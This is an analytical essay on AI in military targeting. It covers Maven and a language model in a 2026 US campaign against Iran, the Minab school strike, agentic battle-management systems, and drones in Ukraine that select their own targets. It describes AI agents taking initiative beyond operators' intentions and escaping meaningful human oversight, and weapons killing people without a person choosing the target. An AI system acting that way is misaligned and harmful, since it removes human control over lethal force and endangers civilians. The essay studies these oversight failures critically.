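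American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 distinct targets with over 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. If both figures are right, about half of those targets were hit on the first day. Neither figure shows how many targets the software proposed and how many were already in American war plans.

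An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the average gap between strikes and a poor measure of how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because several teams can work at once and staff had prepared some targets before the war. An officer's figures, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, are a better guide to individual workload. He estimated that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes.

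The time savings in preparation were larger. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that drawing up lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Newcastle University (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying that AI could turn processes that took hours or even days into seconds. He was describing processes in general, so his statement does not show that officers approved strikes in seconds.

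Newcastle University also describes the staffing comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a cut from 2,000 people to 20, although no single unit shrank that much. Maven is said to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour, but Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency in charge of Maven's computer vision, described these as "choosing and dismissing targets", so the total includes rejections.

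The role of language models is less clear. Computer vision finds objects in images, whereas a language model can summarise reports, translate messages or answer an officer's questions about a target. War on the Rocks reports that Maven ran Claude, Anthropic's model, and helped to generate and prioritise targets during the war. According to the essay that skybrian reposted, Maven produced the target packages, not Claude. Both accounts could be true if Claude handled text while other software in Maven built and ranked the target list. Neither identifies a strike in which Claude's output changed the choice of target.

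The military may not be able to tell what part AI played in a particular strike. In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that Maven's algorithms had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Unless a military records what its software contributed to a strike, it can't measure how much its human reviewers contributed.

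### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

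Satellite images are the strongest evidence about the cause. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Anyone who examined recent commercial images would have had good reason to doubt that the building was still military.

Most of the other details come from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said the main intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

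The officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets after the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault. They blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm as well. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had reduced its team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake.

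The evidence about AI is weaker. According to the officials, some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing reported so far shows that AI chose the target by itself. The wrong classification was years old and could have misled a staff working entirely on paper, though that staff would have worked more slowly and might have caught it.

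After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. If so, software can do part of the checking that some officers wrongly assumed it was doing at Minab.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that this conclusion is not binding. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released its own findings. The Straits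 Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Pentagon leaders intended to hold them until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, so the officials' account may still need correcting.

### Who could have stopped the Minab strike?

American doctrine requires target validation. The staff who validated the Minab target and the commander who approved it each had the authority to reject it.

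They did much worse on independent information. Such evidence existed, but the process did not put it in front of anyone who could refuse the target. Maven took the site's classification from the database, so it could not serve as a check on that database. The 2019 note was in a separate system, and the people whose work included mapping nearby civilians never saw the file. Commercial images were available, but as far as the public accounts show, nobody was assigned to compare them with the database.

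The officials describe a compressed schedule but don't say how long was spent checking this site. The strikes had to land close together because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but that doesn't explain why the checks had to be hurried, since the building was a fixed site that had been there for years. The public accounts also don't show whether an officer could have delayed a single target without repercussions, or whether anyone tried.

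The strike failed the information test, which is enough to conclude that nobody at Central Command made an informed decision about whether to strike a school. The officers decided to strike a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, which is what the database listed at the site. To judge whether human review was ineffective across the whole campaign, outsiders would need to know how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected that day, and why.

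### Errors that feed into one another

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published in July 2026 with the AI Now Institute, uses a fictional strike to show how human review can fail even when people take part at every stage. Algorithms searching satellite images flag a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so she has to trust a machine translation. It contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol.

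Registration data links the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another system has given him a risk score of seven out of ten, the minimum for classifying someone as a member of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes translated social media posts, six calls to enemy personnel and three trips near a base. She skips some of it and confirms the score. Her commanders quickly send a drone. Its software identifies crates and "military-aged males", and her unit urgently recommends a strike.

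Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes such a process as a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. She adds in the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept the recommendations without corroborating them. The story contains at least five machine outputs that matter: the translation, the phone's owner, the risk score, the crates and the men's ages. If each were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all five would be right 77 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees five separate items on a screen may well think they confirm one another, when a mistake in the first led the analyst to look for the others.

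The story is fictional and simplified, though Airwars says the technology in it is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The missing translator and the three-minute limit are part of the fiction, so the story shows how a mistake could survive several human checks but not how often one does. The 77 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because real staff can use a later observation to correct an earlier one. For example, seeing a child climb out of one of the trucks ought to stop the strike.

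### The commanders' reply

Former commanders tend to compare these systems with their old staffs, which missed a lot. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. His standard is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgement over the use of force. Cooper likewise says humans retain final authority over what to attack and when.

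Votel's point is serious, because an analyst can't judge footage they never see. But seeing more doesn't guarantee understanding it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software improved detection, but nobody established who was in the vehicle.

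Shabibi also examined the American campaign in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. The harm increased, but this doesn't show that Maven was the cause, because the number of strikes that used it remains classified and the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. Shabibi also worked on the invented-strike project and co-wrote the investigation into al-Rawi's death, so the three pieces of research are not independent.

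A War on the Rocks article makes a more detailed case for human review. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths but also involved in secret ceasefire talks. Striking him would be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks. Choosing between the strike and the talks requires someone to weigh aims that have no common measure and to answer for the result.

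The article nevertheless accepts that armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at the new speed. It proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person decides. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. The commander could then still have final authority, as Cooper promises, but would be choosing only from the options the software had selected.

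### Judgement displaced before the approval

Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, centres her argument on this narrowing. In April 2026 she wrote about agents built on language models, which could take over fusing data and managing a battle. She does not claim that existing products work this way, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the defence company Anduril, is built around such an agent. She expects armed forces to adopt such agents, partly because the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for them in everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

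Older software follows steps its designers fixed in advance, such as asking for human help whenever its confidence falls below a set level. An agent can decide for itself when it has enough evidence, send another drone to look, or carry on without asking anyone, an ability Davidovic calls *initiative*. *Interpretation* is the agent's ability to make sense of messy and conflicting material, such as a patrol's mention of "a small convoy" and a video that shows four vehicles. The agent also breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals, reorders them as circumstances change, and uses its memory of earlier events to judge new ones. All four abilities make it more useful than older software, and each transfers a morally important choice from a person to the agent.

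People want human judgement in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility and human dignity, but she thinks they should all agree that, at a minimum, a person's judgement must be an important part of the explanation of why a strike happened. The data that identifies a target is usually a large part of why forces hit that target rather than another. If an AI agent selected and interpreted the data, the officer's approval explains little, even though the strike could not have happened without it.

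She considers three replies. One is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She answers that an agent which rewrites its own plans can stray so far from anyone's intentions that those intentions no longer explain the result. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She thinks only another AI system could keep up with it, so human supervisors would judge whether the software was working properly rather than whether the target was right.

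For targeting, the most important reply is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but she makes this mistake because the officer left out the video.

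Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic. She recommends better testing, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns against treating a final sign-off as the main protection, because this can distract governments from more effective measures. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

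### Human staffs filter too

The difficulty with the prosecutor example is that its filter is a person. Commanders have always relied on staff who choose which reports to pass on. If this filtering displaces a commander's judgement, it did so long before AI, and nobody concluded that generals did not make decisions.

Davidovic can answer that when analysts filter the evidence, the judgement that explains the strike moves from the commander to the analysts but is still human. Investigators can question those analysts. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. With an AI agent, there may be no person to ask, and the agent's account of its reasons may be inaccurate. An armed force that uses one agent everywhere could also repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets, while twenty analysts would probably make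 different mistakes and might notice one another's.

But the human filter failed at Minab. An analyst noticed the changes and wrote them down, but the note never reached the people who needed it. An agent with access to both systems and the initiative to search them might have found the note and flagged the target, using the same abilities that worry Davidovic. Her argument shows that final approval can be meaningless, but not that an agent makes it more so than a badly organised staff does.

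Much depends on whether the person approving can check the evidence behind the file. The prosecutor could have asked the police whether the suspect had an alibi, and if she had the time and the duty to ask, her failure to do so is also part of the explanation. The same is true of an officer who can see what the agent discarded, open the original images and send someone to check. Davidovic is right about an officer who has only the agent's summary.

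Armed forces could test before a war whether final human approval stops strikes on false targets. In an exercise, they could plant false targets, such as a school with an old military classification. One group of officers would get an AI agent's summary, a second would get the summary, the discarded evidence and an analyst to question, and a third would get files prepared by human staff. If the officers with access to the evidence stopped many more of the false strikes, the final approval would be worth keeping and paying for. If all three groups approved the false targets about equally often, the money would be better spent on keeping the target database up to date.

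## Weapons that select their own targets

Nobody approves the particular target of an autonomous weapon system, so there is no final approval to test. Human decision-makers are therefore formally displaced at this step, however carefully officers read their files. Outsiders mostly struggle to establish whether a weapon selected its own target or flew to one a person had picked.

### Air defence, the oldest case

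Navies accepted weapons that select their own targets decades ago because people were too slow to defend a ship against missiles. One that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 67 seconds. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search the sky, track an approaching missile and fire at it without waiting for an order.

Phalanx fires only at objects whose speed, course and distance fall within limits that people set beforehand, so it ignores a slow aircraft or one that is flying away. Engineers call these limits an envelope. Phalanx's envelope is narrow, because very little apart from a missile flies low and fast straight at a warship, and the gun reaches only a couple of kilometres. The crew is also on board and can switch the gun off.

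Some newer air defences leave more of the decision to a person. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that its latest interceptor drones carry out most of an interception themselves, but only after an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage, according to Outlook India.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The American Patriot system defends a much larger area than a ship's gun, and friendly aircraft often fly through it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

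On the night of 22 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, but the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

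The crew had the authority to hold fire, but their main evidence was the classification they needed to doubt, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the classification was right, the missile was heading for their radar, so holding fire on a hunch meant risking their lives.

On 2 April another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed Nathan White, an American navy pilot. Nobody had noticed that the order would start an attack, so the officer never used the veto.

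The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had faced nine ballistic missiles in a war with 41,000 coalition sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, better displays and better training. This is some evidence that armed forces can restore a human role, though the army still had its operators and only needed to retrain them.

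### Why jamming favours guidance on board

A small attack drone usually depends on two radio links, one carrying video to the pilot and one carrying commands back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times (20²) as strong as the commands. Jammers are usually near whatever they protect, so the pilot often loses control in the last seconds of the flight, when steering needs to be most precise.

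*Terminal guidance* lets software finish the attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of the Lupynis, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it by hand and selected a car that an employee was driving. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the onboard computer steered the drone to the car by following it in the camera image. The computer can take over for the last 500 metres.

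Distance and uncertainty are stronger reasons than jamming for letting software pick the target. A pilot cannot pick a lorry that is beyond the reach of any link or that nobody has found yet. Jamming is a reason for software to steer, but a pilot can still pick the target first, as this one did. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which no radio jammer can block.

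### What the person picks and what the software picks

With terminal guidance, the pilot picks the object and the software only follows it. If the pilot picks it from 500 metres away, a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour hits 20 seconds later. Someone may walk into its path during that time, but the drone is still attacking what the pilot selected. The Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon excludes this case.

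A person can instead pick an area and let the software pick an object inside it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives onto a radar that gives off the right signal. Ukraine's Hornet drones look for a wider range of objects. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence analysts Janes, says that Ukraine can send hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. If a Hornet flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it arrives more than an hour and a half after the decision to launch it, and the traffic on the road below has changed by then.

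In the widest form of search, nobody has picked an area or an object. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, comes close to describing this in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, where he says that an operator can tell a drone to fly in a certain direction until it sees the first warehouse. The operator has still set a direction and a type of target, and the battery limits the drone's range. But a drone that can fly 40 kilometres in any direction could reach about 5,000 square kilometres, compared with 0.8 square kilometres for a search within 500 metres of a chosen point. The person who launches it would have to know that every matching building in that larger area was a lawful target.

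### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times concluded in August that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software had then selected the exact target, probably propane tanks, with nobody in control.

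Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, lists the evidence from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. None of their findings alone establishes who selected the target.

| What investigators reported | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody steered the drone in flight | A preset route to preset coordinates |
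| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could run recognition software | The same computer can handle navigation alone |
| Terrain images in its memory | The drone compared the ground with stored pictures to stay on course | Navigation of this kind requires no choice of target |
| Code showing which types of object it had learned to recognise | The software could find a propane tank by itself | Operators may have marked one particular tank before launch |

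The code for recognising propane tanks is the strongest evidence that the drone does more than follow a route. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* also notes that a missing antenna would not be enough to show this. The Polish newspaper cites Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, who described the drone as a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

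Rzeczpospolita reports that the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building, so its target can't be inferred from the point of impact. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the fatal one. The account of what the fatal drone contained therefore rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country has an interest in publicising Russian conduct. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target.

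If the account is right, a person still made the gravest decision, to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software chose which part of it to hit. Without a pilot, no one had a last chance to see people on the forecourt and turn away, although a pilot ordered to hit the station might well have carried on.

### Why wreckage and video seldom settle it

The same camera and computer can follow an object that a pilot selected or search for one without a pilot. The software and its settings determine which they do, but an explosion usually destroys this evidence and an army can encrypt it. The computer from Zaporizhzhia was unusually informative because it wasn't encrypted. Video is often even less helpful, because it shows a target growing larger in the frame whether or not a pilot marked it a few seconds earlier.

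An antenna on a drone is weak evidence that a person chooses its targets, because the drone may still be able to attack after losing its link. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had selected and killed a person by itself, and the manufacturer later said that an operator has to choose the target.

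To determine whether a weapon selected its own target, investigators would need the mission file and the flight log. The mission file would show whether operators had entered coordinates, a picture of one object or a general type. The flight log would show which objects the software had compared and which it had followed. The kind of treaty that Human Rights Watch (2026) wants governments to negotiate would also be hard to verify, because inspectors would rarely have either record.

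### How common the functions are

Terminal guidance is the best documented of these capabilities. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly two million it produced that year. A guidance module that costs $50 to $100 has since gone into mass production. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis by October 2026.

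These numbers are weak evidence about drones that select their own targets. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes both countries racing to automate targeting. But the institute found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Some operations that look autonomous are also remotely controlled. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked a position near Lyptsi with ground robots instead of infantry, but people were steering the robots.

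The evidence that some weapons select their own targets became stronger in 2026. In the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians found no equipment for an operator to control it, but they found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. V2Us have also selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. The Decoder reports that CSIS found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield, which is hard to reconcile with Bondar's judgement unless that finding refers only to Ukraine's own systems.

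Estimates of scale vary even more. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported large numbers of AI-enabled Molniya drones three days before the petrol station strike. Yet Beskrestnov said in July that target-selecting systems were in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Both accounts could be right if Russia tests its drones by launching many of them. The public evidence contains no reliable count of strikes in which software picked the target.

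Ukraine's own use is no easier to measure. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing target-selecting systems in Crimea, but Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays, as unconfirmed, a report that drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight during a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure named Kokhanovskyy says that the drones had no connection and sent no video. Someone must therefore have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a separate surveillance drone, and without that evidence the claim rests largely on his word.

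### American investment

The United States is spending heavily on autonomy, although much of the money goes to machines that won't select targets. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 nevertheless included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about $9.4 billion of it for aircraft. The total includes surveillance and transport systems, so it is an upper limit on planned spending for autonomous weapons.

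In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new warfare command focused on developing autonomous weapons, including drones, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The following month the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help officers make tactical decisions. Six of the 10 officials it surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Because the survey covered only 10 projects, a mixture of weapons and other tools, it cannot show what share of the more than 300 would act without approval.

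Hegseth's reasoning resembles the competitive argument. In January he said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from systems that don't do quite what people intend. If officials act on that view, they may remove a human from a decision before anyone has shown that the software is better than the person it replaces.

### What an armed force gains

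The largest measured gain comes from terminal guidance, which raises the share of small attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to CSIS figures reported in The Decoder. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high hit rates. If a drone costs $500 and 15 per cent hit, each hit costs about $3,300. With a $75 guidance module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, each hit costs about $770. The saving would be large even if the reported hit rates were somewhat inflated.

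The pilot still picks the target in these attacks, so the saving is not a reason to remove that choice. Automatic selection lets hundreds of drones search a supply route without hundreds of pilots, and attack lorries that no pilot could see in time. Radio detectors also give no warning of a drone that has no radio link. Such a drone might hit fewer bystanders than an exhausted pilot watching a poor video feed, but only if it recognises targets reliably.

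### What a camera can recognise

The simplest limit on automatic target recognition is distance. A drone camera with a 60-degree field of view and pictures 1,920 pixels wide captures a width of about 1,155 metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a lorry six metres long spans only 10 pixels. At 300 metres the lorry spans 33. A narrower lens gives more detail but covers less ground. CSIS found that the range of automatic recognition in combat had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour covers one kilometre in 40 seconds.

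Snow, decoys, dust, camouflage and damage to a vehicle can all mislead a drone's recognition software. Snow and decoys have misled Maven's. Russian and Ukrainian forces also use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising the model may not show which side a tank belongs to. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary for at least the medium term.

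Whether a target is lawful often depends on facts that its appearance doesn't reveal, so better cameras would not remove the hardest limit. A propane tank looks the same whether it supplies an army or heats people's homes. The law protects a wounded soldier who can no longer fight but not a soldier lying in wait, and the two may look much alike. A ship's gun can largely avoid this problem because an object flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second is almost certainly an attack.

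## Whether a human check improves the decision

A pilot watching the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia through the drone's camera could not have told whether a propane tank supplied an army either, because a person who sees only what the software sees is missing the same information. The usual argument for keeping a human gatekeeper is that people catch what machines miss. Studies in companies, laboratories and a military academy have mostly found that this is true only under particular conditions. Without those conditions, a human check can make decisions worse.

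### What a check is worth

The earlier test of whether a review pays for itself left out the harm that a reviewer does by rejecting correct recommendations. With that harm included, the value of checking *N* recommendations is

*V* = *N* × [*e* × *q* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *r* × *R* − *D*]

As before, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *q* is the share of those errors that she catches, and *L* is the harm avoided each time she catches one. She also rejects a share *r* of the correct recommendations, and each rejection does harm *R*. The cost of delay per recommendation, *D*, now includes her wages.

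Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Suppose also that each wrong one that goes ahead costs £1,000, and each correct one that a reviewer rejects costs £200.

| | Careful reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 (20%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 19 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| Harm avoided | £40,000 | £10,000 |
| Harm from wrong rejections | £3,800 | £7,600 |
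| Cost of delay (£10 or £2 each) | £10,000 | £2,000 |
| Value of the check | £26,200 | £400 |

The hurried check causes a fifth as much delay as the careful one, but it has almost no value. This would not be clear from the number of rejections, which is similar for both: the hurried reviewer rejects 48 recommendations and the careful reviewer rejects 59.

If better software made only five errors in 1,000, even the careful reviewer's check would lose almost £10,000. The check would avoid a loss only if each error caught saved about £3,500, which is plausible for a batch of contaminated chicken but not for a few surplus packs.

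The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Leaving delay aside, the hurried reviewer does more good than harm only if an error that goes ahead is at least 3.8 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. For a routine order, too much stock and too little may cost about the same, in which case the shop would do better without her. In targeting, a strike on a school is far worse than leaving a missile launcher intact for another day, so even the ten errors she catches could justify the review. The other 40 would still go ahead, though, and people earlier in the chain might take less care because they expected her to catch their mistakes.

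The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can see the errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may share errors because both rely on the same datasets or conventional assumptions. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from a database that the careful reviewer also uses. With the same effort, she can then catch only 80 per cent of the other 20, and the value of her check falls from £26,200 to £2,200.

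### Planners who adjust forecasts

The longest record of what people do when they can overrule software comes from commerce. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with what customers then bought. The software produced a forecast for each product, and planners could change it if they knew something relevant, such as a coming promotion. In three of the four companies, their changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it.

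*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives separate results for the four companies. Planners at the three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and household products, changed between 61 and 92 per cent of the monthly forecasts. Planners at the fourth company, a retailer, changed 8 to 14 per cent of the weekly forecasts in two product groups.

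| Change made by planners | Median error of the software's forecast | Median error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they doubled the typical error. In half of these cases, sales came in below the software's figure, so the planners should have lowered it or left it alone. Their smaller increases were in the right direction only 36 per cent of the time. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to optimism, since people who plan a promotion expect it to work.

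Changing a forecast in the right direction reduces the error only if the change is not too large. If the software forecasts 100 packs and customers buy 120, a planner who raises the figure to 110 halves the error, but one who raises it to 150 increases it. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the average error from 29 to 40 per cent, because some of them were much too large.

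The forecasting software these planners used was weak. For every group of forecasts at the retailer, assuming that this week's sales would match last week's gave a smaller median error than either the software or the planners. A planner who can improve on such software might not improve on a modern forecasting model. But some of the planners' changes may have been attempts to repair bad forecasts rather than to add news from the market.

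In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), a report for practitioners on the same four companies, Fildes and Goodwin ask what would happen to accuracy if planners made half as many changes. They found that all four companies adjusted forecasts too often.

### When an override helps

A field experiment at a car-parts retailer measured how human overrides affected profit rather than forecast accuracy. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants who overrode the company's software reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. The effect depended on the product's age, with overrides raising profit for products whose sales were still growing and lowering it for mature and declining ones.

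A likely explanation is that the software has little data on a newer part, while a merchant may have heard from garages which cars are coming in for repair. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the software has plenty of data and the merchant probably has nothing to add. This explanation would also fit the forecasting results, because planners tend to make large changes when they have firm news and small ones when the number merely looks wrong to them.

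A person has an advantage over an AI in an unusual case only if she knows something about it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people worked with an AI on three difficult tasks. They did no better than the AI alone, even on examples unlike those it had learned from. The material was unfamiliar to the participants too, and they had no contacts to ask about it, as a merchant might.

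People can spot some pricing errors without inside knowledge. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, an error that cost many small vendors up to £100,000. A shop assistant would have stopped these prices, but so would a line of code that blocks prices outside a sensible range. According to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products at Zalando, a large European online retailer, while managers monitor the results and can override them without having to approve every price.

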